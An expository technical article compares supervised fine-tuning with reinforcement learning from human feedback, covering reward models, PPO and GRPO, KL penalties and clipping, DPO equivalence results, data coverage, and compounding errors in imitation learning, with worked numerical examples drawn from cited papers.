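# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and supervised fine-tuning: what each can teach, and what the KL penalty and clipping do

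## How language models are tuned by imitation and by reward

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model continues documents well but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible document. The training that turns such a model into an assistant is called post-training.

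Post-training works in two basic ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on answers supplied by someone else. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the model generate its own answers and trains it on a score for each. The scores come from a second network fitted to human comparisons of answers. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summarisation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions of every kind. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by nearly the same procedure. Whether reward can teach a model something that imitation cannot depends on what each method does to the model and on what we mean by "teach".

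### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model fits this description. For a prompt x and an answer y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

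An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 thus has a probability of 0.36.

Reinforcement learning can treat either each token or the whole answer as an action. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has generated so far, and choosing a token appends it to that text, so the environment adds no randomness. The difficulty is the number of choices, about 32,000 at every step for Meta's LLaMA models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, instead treats the complete answer as a single action. Both describe the same model, and RLHF draws on both because people judge whole answers while the training algorithm adjusts the probabilities of single tokens.

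### Imitating given answers

SFT starts from a set of prompts with an answer to each and adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to make those answers more probable. The loss for one answer, which training tries to make small, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. Pretraining uses the same loss. Lambert explains that SFT differs mainly in its data and in masking the prompt. The sum includes only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to respond to users rather than predict what they type.

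Under this loss, the model conditions at each position on the earlier tokens of the supplied answer, even if it would have generated different ones. The loss has no term for any other answer, so a bad answer that is absent from the data loses probability only because probabilities must sum to one.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote most of the answers in a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Training made 16 passes through this set. The loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, but further passes still raised the reward model's score and human ratings. Answer quality evidently differs from the probability of the demonstrations, even though this method optimises only that probability. Later recipes use far more data. Tülu 3, a fully documented recipe from the research institute Ai2, uses about a million examples at this stage, most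 of them synthetic.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Good demonstrations are expensive, and for some qualities it is unclear what a demonstration should look like. Liu and colleagues note that a single correct answer captures properties such as politeness, tone and creativity badly, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, SFT copies behaviour that people find desirable without stating what makes it so, whereas RLHF tries to recover the objective behind people's judgements and then optimises it. RLHF assumes that a single number per answer can express the objective and that a network can learn to compute that number.

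OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, over roughly 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The network that learns from them, the reward model, is usually a language model whose final layer gives one score, r(x, y), instead of probabilities for the next token. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

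P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to choose either. They should choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Fitting the reward model means minimising −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over all pairs, where y_c is the answer the labeler chose and y_r is the one the labeler rejected. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Because the absolute level of a reward is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

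The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true quality of an answer. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted those labelers' choices with 72% accuracy and other labelers' choices with about 70%, which is close to the limit set by human disagreement. But most of the compared answers came from models that had only gone through SFT, and the next stage moves the policy away from those models, towards kinds of answers on which nobody has checked the score.

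### Updating the policy on its own answers

The last stage needs prompts but no human answers; InstructGPT used about 31,000. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the weights so that better answers become more probable and worse ones less. Algorithms that do this by following a gradient of the expected reward are policy-gradient methods. In the standard form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out, each token contributes

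Aₜ × ∇_θ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The second factor is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make the token more probable. SFT uses the same direction for the tokens it is given. In the policy gradient, the policy generates the tokens itself, and each token's term is multiplied by Aₜ. When Aₜ is negative, the update lowers the token's probability.

This weight is the advantage, which measures how much better the token or answer turned out than expected. If typical answers to the same prompt score 6, an answer that scores 5 has a negative advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced and OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict the reward still to come from each point in an answer, and uses that prediction as the baseline for the advantage. Subtracting such a baseline makes individual gradients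 much less noisy without changing their average.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the company DeepSeek, does not use the additional network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

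Training data is on-policy if the answers come from the model being trained, and offline if they were fixed in advance, as human demonstrations are. PPO is nearly on-policy. According to Lambert, it commonly takes one to four gradient steps on each batch of answers before generating a new one. From the second step onwards, the answers in the batch come from a slightly earlier version of the model, called the old policy.

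For tasks with a checkable result, a program can replace the reward model and give a verifiable reward. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 receives 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely in this way. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also removes the separate reward model, but it keeps the human comparisons and trains the policy on them directly.

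In practice, developers combine these methods. Xiaomi first trained MiMo-V2-Flash with general SFT. It then trained specialist models for separate domains, using more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning. Finally, it merged their skills into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the final model generates answers, the specialist models score them, and the final model learns from the scores. Lambert presents MiMo-V2-Flash as an early example of a recipe that several laboratories now use.

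### KL divergence and its two directions

To discuss how far training moves a model, one needs a measure of the distance between two policies. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise, but it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the two matters. Take two possible answers, with P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5). Then

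KL(P || Q) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 ≈ 0.37 nats

KL(Q || P) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51 nats

KL divergence is an average over the distribution written first. The reverse KL, KL(policy || reference), compares the policy with the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. It averages over the policy's own answers, so it is large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. The forward KL, KL(reference || policy), averages over the reference model's answers and is large when the policy almost never gives some of them. For example, if the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and the policy stops giving the second altogether, the reverse KL is only 0.69 nats, while the forward KL is infinite.

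Post-training uses both directions of KL divergence. Chaudhari and colleagues show that minimising the pretraining loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the data distribution to the model, because the two differ only by the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model's weights. The same argument applies to SFT, with the supplied answers in place of the pretraining text. SFT therefore pushes the model to give some probability to every answer in its data. The penalty that RLHF puts on distance from the reference model is a reverse KL.

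### Two limits that work on different distances

RLHF with PPO restrains changes to the policy in two ways that are often confused. The KL penalty penalizes divergence from a fixed reference model, which in InstructGPT was the SFT model. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%, relative to the policy that generated the current batch, so the point of comparison changes as training proceeds.

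Part of the confusion comes from the original PPO paper, which also describes a KL penalty, as an alternative or a supplement to clipping. Schulman and colleagues measured that penalty against the old policy. They worked on simulated robots and Atari games, where a policy starts out random and has no earlier behaviour worth preserving. A language model already has most of its abilities when RLHF begins, so developers have a reason to keep it close to its starting point as well.

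Updates that each stay within the clipping range can add up to a large KL penalty. Suppose that a token has a probability of 1% in the reference model and that every batch multiplies that probability by 1.2, the upper edge of the clipping range. After 25 batches, the token's probability is about 95%, although no single batch has exceeded the limit. The logarithm of the ratio between its current and reference probabilities has grown from 0 to about 4.6 nats, and the KL penalty applies to the full amount each time the token occurs.

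### Three senses of "can teach"

The claim that RLHF can teach what SFT cannot has several readings, and people who disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions.

It may be a claim about reach, meaning that with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, one method can arrive at a policy that the other cannot. Such a claim has to be settled by proof, and the question is less favourable to RLHF than it may seem, because the definition of SFT does not require the supplied answers to come from people. Answers sampled from a model that has already gone through RLHF also count as demonstrations.

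The claim may instead be about data. Labelers who could not write a good sonnet may still recognise the better of two, so a few thousand comparisons can carry information that the same labelers' demonstrations would lack. The comparison then depends on the amounts used and how they are measured, since the methods can rank differently by hours of human work, sampled answers or computing time.

The claim may instead be about what the methods tend to produce. Real training starts from a particular model and stops after a limited number of steps. Many policies fit the same training data about equally well but behave differently on unfamiliar prompts. Only experiments can show which of these policies a method produces, and a result for one model and learning rate may not hold for another.

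These readings are related. If a method cannot reach a policy, it will never learn that policy from any amount of data or produce it in an ordinary run. But a method that can reach a policy in principle may still need an impractical number of examples to learn it, or may reliably settle on a different one. A proof that SFT and RLHF can reach the same policies would therefore not establish whether we should expect them to.

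## When imitation and reward training reach the same model

To find out whether SFT or reward training can reach a policy that the other cannot, it helps to write down their gradients for a whole answer instead of a single token. With E for an average, SFT moves the weights along

E over y from the data [ ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) ]

and the policy gradient moves them along

E over y from the policy [ r(x, y) × ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) ]

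With a simple enough reward, the whole difference comes down to which answers the training set contains.

### Imitating one's own correct answers

Suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, uses this reward directly as the weight, with no baseline. Incorrect answers then contribute nothing, and the policy gradient becomes

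p(x) × E over the policy's correct answers [ ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) ]

where p(x) is the fraction of the policy's answers to x that are correct. Apart from the factor p(x), this is the gradient of SFT on the model's own correct answers. If the model generates eight answers and two are correct, REINFORCE adds up the gradients of those two and divides by eight, while SFT adds up the same two and divides by two. The direction is identical. Over many prompts, p(x) gives more weight to the prompts that the model already solves often, and SFT does the same if its training set keeps every correct answer.

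When the answers are fresh samples from the current policy, the baseline that PPO and GRPO subtract from the reward only reduces noise and doesn't change the direction of the average gradient. The baseline gives incorrect answers a negative weight, but imitating correct answers also makes incorrect ones less likely, because probabilities sum to one.

REINFORCE and SFT match for only a single step. REINFORCE then draws new answers from the updated policy, whereas SFT usually continues with the old ones. STaR, ReST and ReST-EM fall between the two, because they sample answers from a model, keep the good ones and fine-tune the model on those. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) classes all three as reward-weighted SFT and attributes their stability to leaving out the bad answers, which gives the objective an upper limit. If bad answers in a fixed data set were included with negative weights,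 the objective would have no upper limit, because their log-probabilities can fall indefinitely.

### Copying a model that reward has trained

SFT can also reproduce an RLHF-trained model exactly, given unlimited samples from it and a network that can represent it. This is because SFT minimises the forward KL from the distribution of its training answers to the model being trained.

Developers routinely fine-tune smaller models on the outputs of reward-trained ones, which transfers much, but not all, of the performance. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) compares DeepSeek's R1 with a much smaller model distilled from it using about 800,000 examples. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, R1 scores 79.8% and the distilled model 72.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they score 71.5%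 and 62.1%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, scores 26.7% and 49.0% on the two tests. The distilled model's lower scores may be due to its smaller size as much as to imitation.

Reward training can also arrive at a policy that SFT has produced. One can set the reward to the log of the ratio between the target policy's probability and the reference model's, with a KL penalty of strength β = 1. The objective then equals minus the reverse KL from the trained policy to the target, so it is highest when the two policies are identical. This is impractical because it requires the target policy in advance, but it shows that, in principle, neither method can reach policies that the other can't.

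The two methods still differ in their supply of data. SFT can copy an RL-trained model only after someone has trained one and sampled from it. Whatever the reward contributed is already in those samples, and SFT only transfers it to the new model.

### SFT as reward training with a logarithm

Qin and Springenberg take the comparison further for SFT on filtered data, where someone collects answers from a reference policy and keeps only the successful ones. The expected reward of a new policy π can be written as an average over the reference policy's answers, each weighted by the ratio u = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). For every positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Substituting the right-hand side gives

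expected reward ≥ E over y from the reference [ r(x, y) × log π(y | x) ] + constant

With rewards of 0 and 1, the average on the right is the SFT objective on the successful answers, up to a constant factor, so filtered SFT maximises a lower bound on the reward. The argument holds only if rewards are non-negative and the policy gives only answers that the reference policy could also give. The bound is exact at u = 1 and loosens as the policy moves away from the reference policy. At u = 2 the right-hand side is 1.69, and at u = 10 it is 3.3.

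Qin and Springenberg illustrate the effect of this looseness with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, while the left gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A reference policy pulls each equally often. Among its successes, right pulls outnumber left pulls two to one, so SFT on the successes produces a policy that pulls right two thirds of the time. The new policy's average reward is 5/6, compared with 3/4 for the reference policy and a possible 1. Qin and Springenberg attribute the shortfall to filtering, which discards what the failures could have taught. Stale data explains it equally well. If one repeatedly sampled from the latest policy, filtered and retrained, the odds in favour of the right lever would double each round, to 4:1, 8:1 and so on, and SFT would approach the optimum.

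Their remedy, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), keeps the fixed data but weights each answer by how much more probable it has become since training began, within limits. It finds the optimal policy in the two-lever example. They also used it to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. The resulting model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, against 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same traces, a difference of three problems out of 30. It scored 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, against 60.6% for ordinary SFT, and the two were nearly level on MATH 500.

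In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrite the SFT gradient on ordinary demonstrations as an average over the policy's own answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration y* exactly and 0 otherwise, and the reward is multiplied by 1/π(y* | x). A demonstration that the policy would produce once in a thousand attempts therefore gets a weight of 1,000. *GFT* (2026) gives a similar derivation. Wu and colleagues blame this weight for unstable training and poor generalisation, and they cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, a method they call dynamic fine-tuning (DFT).

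Under an exact-match reward, the expected reward is the probability p of the demonstrated answer, so reward training raises p, while SFT raises log p. For a single token, SFT pushes the logit, the raw score from which the network computes the token's probability, with a strength of 1 − p, and DFT pushes it with a strength of p(1 − p). If the model gives the token a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99 under SFT and about 0.01 under DFT. SFT's push never exceeds 1, so the weight of 1,000 does not produce a huge push. It only compensates for how rarely the policy would have produced the demonstration. The main effect of DFT is that the model learns little from tokens it finds improbable.

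Whether that helps depends on the task. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested DFT on mathematics and medical questions. It also added a forward KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, a combination called ASFT. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Task, model and number of examples | Starting model | SFT | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
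| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 100,000 (Wu and colleagues) | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 | – |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B, 100,000 (Zhu and colleagues) | 12.6 | 19.2 | 26.0 | 30.5 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 10,000 (Zhu and colleagues) | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 100,000 (Zhu and colleagues) | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.0 |

Training with DFT on 10,000 medical examples made the model worse. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the model concentrates on examples to which it already assigns high probability and drifts away from its starting point. This would fit a task made up of facts the model has not yet learned, since DFT gives those tokens less weight. Adding the KL penalty to ordinary SFT lowered the medical score to 31.0, so the penalty is not enough by itself.

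*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the two corrected losses, which are similar. DFT weights a token by its current probability, and iw-SFT weights it by that probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Both move SFT towards the policy gradient without new data, and their large gains in mathematics suggest that part of the improvement people credit to reward training comes from the form of the loss.

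### Why a reward model should add nothing

In all these comparisons the reward was given. RLHF first has to learn the reward from human preferences, then train the policy on it. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask what learning a reward first adds, given that methods such as DPO can train the policy directly on the preferences.

They start from the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source. In RLHF, the source is human preference and the data are the comparisons. The reward model is computed from the comparisons, and fitting it can lose some of their information. The policy's own samples involve no human, so sampling cannot add any. All the information about people's preferences that reaches the policy was therefore already in the comparisons.

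Swamy and colleagues then prove that under ideal conditions the detour leads to exactly the same policy. To train a policy directly on comparisons, one can take the reward model's loss and put the log-probability of the answer in the place of its score:

−log σ( log π(y_c | x) − log π(y_r | x) )

where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. Suppose that the reward network and the policy network can express the same functions, so that every available scoring rule is the log-probability of some available policy and the other way round. Minimising the same loss over the same functions must give the same result, and the best reward model is then the log-probability of the best directly trained policy. RLHF's second stage, with an entropy bonus that favours spreading probability over many answers, turns scores into probabilities proportional to e^r. That undoes the logarithm and returns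 the directly trained policy.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and people prefer A 80% of the time. The reward model learns to score A higher by log 4 ≈ 1.39. RLHF with the entropy bonus then makes A four times as likely as B, so A gets 80% and B gets 20%. Fitting the choices by direct training requires the same log-probability difference of 1.39, so it gives the same probabilities.

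This first theorem assumes matching function classes, exact optimisation and no reference model. A companion theorem restores the reference model and shows that DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty have the same solution. It also requires that the network can represent both the best of all possible policies for the DPO loss and the best of all possible policies for the loss without a reference model. Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover. Both proofs assume a unique optimum, with a remark that the argument applies to the whole set of optima if there are several.

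The "likelihood" in the paper's title is the likelihood of people's choices between answers. The theorems equate RLHF with direct training on comparisons, not with SFT on demonstrations. A further theorem does concern demonstrations. It covers a linear version of SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and a sample from the model as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues show that this version has, on average, the same gradient as plain SFT. The extra term pushes down all of the model's own samples equally, so it cancels out on average, for the same reason that a baseline does. This result needs no assumption about function classes.

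### A gap that the theorems do not predict

Swamy and colleagues next designed an experiment to match the ideal conditions as closely as they could. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using OpenAI's public data set of human comparisons. Each policy first went through SFT. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, used the same comparisons, and differed in architecture only by a final layer that outputs a score.

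They used DPO for both offline and online training so that the choice of optimiser would not influence the result. Offline DPO trained on the roughly 93,000 human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new training pair. This sampling happened once, before training, rather than continuously as in PPO. All other settings stayed the same. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and each experiment ran with three random seeds.

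Online training from the SFT model achieved a win rate about 10 to 12 points above offline DPO's, and the lead hardly changed as Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons. Sampling error on 600 posts is about two points, so chance does not explain the difference. A second pass of offline training over the data did not close the gap. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same comparisons as that policy. The improvement also appeared in a measure that does not use GPT-4o, the combination of data fit and closeness to the reference model that, in theory, both methods optimise.

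So at least one of the idealised assumptions fails in a way that favours reward training, and the paper considers six explanations. One is that feedback on the policy's own samples is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues argue against this without running an experiment. They point out that the labels on those samples come from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons, and that in theory one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling. This rules out new information as the cause, but training on relevant answers may still make better use of the existing information.

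### Coverage of the data

A second explanation is that offline methods fail to keep the policy near the reference model. Song, Swamy and colleagues had worked this out a year earlier in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024). They say that data from the reference model covers a policy if the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) stays below some constant C for every prompt and answer. Global coverage means that this holds for all policies, while local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain reverse KL of the reference model. They prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, but that local coverage is enough for RLHF.

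Their counterexample has three possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives two of them with probability 0.5 each and never gives the third. A policy with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has the same DPO loss as the reference model, because the loss depends only on the two answers in the data, whose probabilities have fallen by the same factor. Yet the policy gives the third answer, which nobody has judged, a fifth of the time, and its reverse KL from the reference model is infinite. RLHF estimates the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so it samples the third answer and penalizes it.

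Real language models give every answer some probability, so the infinite penalty becomes a large finite one. RLHF's guarantee also has a condition, which is that the reward model's scores must stay between −R and R. The reverse KL of the trained policy then cannot exceed 2R/β, because beyond that point the KL penalty would outweigh any possible gain in reward. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, the limit is 100 nats, so the guarantee can be loose. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even when the KL is bounded, the probability ratios on single answers can be very large.

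RLHF and DPO give different results here because the reward model's score is bounded. The theorem that they have the same solution, whatever the data cover, assumes that the reward network and the policy network can express the same functions. Bounding the reward model breaks that assumption, because the log-probability ratio that DPO uses as its reward has no bound. Song and colleagues point out that if the reward model could give the third answer an unlimited score, RLHF would fail on the same example.

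Song and colleagues tested the idea with HyPO, which is DPO plus a reverse KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy. On the same summarisation task, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 44.4% under DPO to 50.5%, while the reverse KL fell from 69 to 49 nats. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. The samples needed no labels, so the gain came only from better control of distance. HyPO still scored below PPO, which Swamy and colleagues take as evidence that coverage is only part of the explanation. They add that SimPO, an offline method without a reference model, does well on several benchmarks, and that their own online and offline runs got different results despite using the same form of regularisation. This last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because DPO's built-in regularisation acts only on the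 answers in its data, which differed between the two runs.

### Three more candidates

Online training might be an easier optimisation problem, but both sides of the comparison used the same optimiser. Swamy and colleagues therefore tested whether redundant examples save computation, much as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the solution is already determined. They nearly tripled the training set by having the policy summarise more posts from the SFT data and the reward model rank the summaries, but the win rate barely changed.

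Reward models might also be able to learn from a wider range of data than policies can. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons, which cover summaries from many models, with pairs generated by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. Even with this narrower data, online training on top of offline DPO still improved the policy. But online training that started from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since both methods trained on samples from the same model with different labels. Still, much of online training's original lead disappeared once the offline data came from the policy's own starting point, which is hard to explain without considering where the samples come from.

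The last candidate is that reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a summary: an ordinary reward model, the summed log-probabilities of a policy trained on the comparisons without a reference model, and the score implied by a DPO policy. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices best, and the DPO score predicted them worst. The order was the same in best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n summaries and the scorer picks one. These results support the claim about generalisation, but the reward model was already better on familiar data, and the theory doesn't explain why.

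### Judging is easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues begin their own explanation by observing that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, a difference they call a generation-verification gap. In their maze example, a learner can learn to judge routes from comparisons that prefer routes reaching the exit without crossing a wall to routes that do not. But to learn to walk the maze from any position, it needs examples that show the right direction at every junction.

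To give the next token the right probability, the policy has to account for how good all the possible continuations are, while a reward model scores only the finished text. Taking a logarithm converts a policy into the scores it implies, but converting scores into a policy takes a full run of reinforcement learning. DPO trains the policy's token probabilities directly, so it faces a harder learning problem than a reward model does, even though their losses are similar.

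Simplicity alone does not explain the gap in win rate, because standard learning theory predicts that the two networks need equally many examples if they can express equally many functions. The explanation also requires that large neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions first and need fewer examples when the target is simple. There is a good deal of evidence for this, but no agreed theory. If that holds, fitting a reward model finds a simple judge, and reinforcement learning returns a policy that is optimal for it. RLHF therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple judge, while offline training searches all policies. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* concludes that the two-stage route needs less data.

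A final theorem formalizes the claim by showing that direct training would find the same policy as RLHF if it were restricted to policies that are optimal for simple reward models. The theorem assumes that reinforcement learning can reach the exact optimum for the chosen reward model and that the restricted policy's implied score is itself simple. Nobody knows how to impose this restriction directly, but reinforcement learning on a simple reward model is a convenient way to get its effect.

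Some evidence suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. In best-of-n sampling, reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better.

If this explanation is right, online training should have no advantage where judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways, each time running online DPO on a model already trained with offline DPO.

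One test made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. The length limit fell from 53 tokens to 5, which left almost no planning to do. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Online training raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

The other test made judging harder by replacing human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. To compute this score, a reward model would have to contain the reference summary for every post, and a model that contained those could output them directly. Online training did not improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy could still improve.

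Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a data set of the same size covers them better, which should also narrow the gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the reference summary of a new post, so its rankings are likely to be poor, and online training with a poor reward model should fail under any of the explanations. Varying the amount of data could also test the hypothesis, since the advantage of a simpler judge should vanish with unlimited comparisons. But the gap stayed roughly constant at every data set size that Swamy and colleagues tried. They reply that even the full set is probably far too small to determine a good writer, which may be true but leaves the prediction untested. They claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

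The experiments also test a narrower contrast than RLHF versus SFT. At this stage, both methods used DPO on comparisons, and neither used PPO or demonstrations. The evidence comes from one main task, models of at most 6.9 billion parameters and an automated judge. Swamy and colleagues expect the argument to apply to demonstrations and verifiable rewards too, and to matter more for tasks that need long planning. In their experiments, though, the offline policy had access to the same human judgements as the reward model, whereas a model trained only on demonstrations has no examples of rejected answers.

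## What a model learns from judgements of its own answers

A demonstration shows a competent person's complete answer, but not how to continue after a mistake, which other answers would have been bad, or whether the model has the knowledge the answer draws on. People who believe reward training teaches something beyond SFT usually point to one of these omissions.

### Errors that compound

The oldest version of the argument comes from robotics, where SFT is called behaviour cloning. During training, the learner predicts each step from a history the expert produced, but in use it predicts from a history it produced itself. A small mistake can therefore lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely.

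*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates Ross and Bagnell's result on how bad this can get. In a task with T steps and a loss of at most 1 per step, a learner that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets can have a total loss up to T²ε higher than the expert's. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and it can spoil up to T steps.

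Some tasks really are this bad. In an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

With ε = 1%, this comes to about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 29 in 100 steps. If the learner always continued from a correct history, the figures would be 0.1 and 1.

Ross and colleagues propose dataset aggregation (DAgger) as a remedy. It runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, adds these answers to the training set and retrains on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the excess cost is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the excess grows only in proportion to T. If nobody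 can undo the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

DAgger uses no reward. The expert still demonstrates, but from situations the learner reaches rather than the expert's own. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer on-policy data to offline data, but not to prefer scores to demonstrations. On-policy distillation, which Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash, should bring the same benefit, with specialist models in place of the expert.

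Even the case for on-policy data is weaker than the T² suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) observe in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the classic analysis counts wrong actions, whereas SFT's logarithmic loss brings the learner's distribution over complete answers close to the expert's. If the total reward always lies between 0 and R, and the probability of any set of answers differs by at most δ between the two distributions, then the average rewards differ by at most δR, however long the answers are.

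For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that the shortfall is of the order of

R × log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length of the task does not appear. If every step can earn a reward, R itself grows with T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T². Without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert interactively can do better. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Simplified tests on text generation gave largely the same result, with more exceptions.

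Language models meet some of the theorem's conditions better than others. One network has to handle every step, as a language model does. The learner also has to be able to represent the expert exactly, which is doubtful when a small model imitates a person or a much larger model. The expert has to give the same answer every time, which people do not. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case when every step can earn a reward. Growth is linear again if mistakes are recoverable, a condition much like DAgger's.

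### Taking back a mistake

The usual reason for interactive training is that it teaches a learner to recover from its own mistakes. A car that drifts, for example, can steer back to the middle of the road, where the expert's demonstrations apply again. Swamy and colleagues object that this reason does not obviously apply to a language model unless it has some way to backtrack. The model can only add tokens, so a false sentence in a summary stays there.

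This objection is strong when the whole text is being judged. It is much weaker for a mathematics problem where the reward depends only on the final answer, because the model can write that the last step was wrong and return to an earlier one. The abandoned step remains in the text, but its only drawback is the added length.

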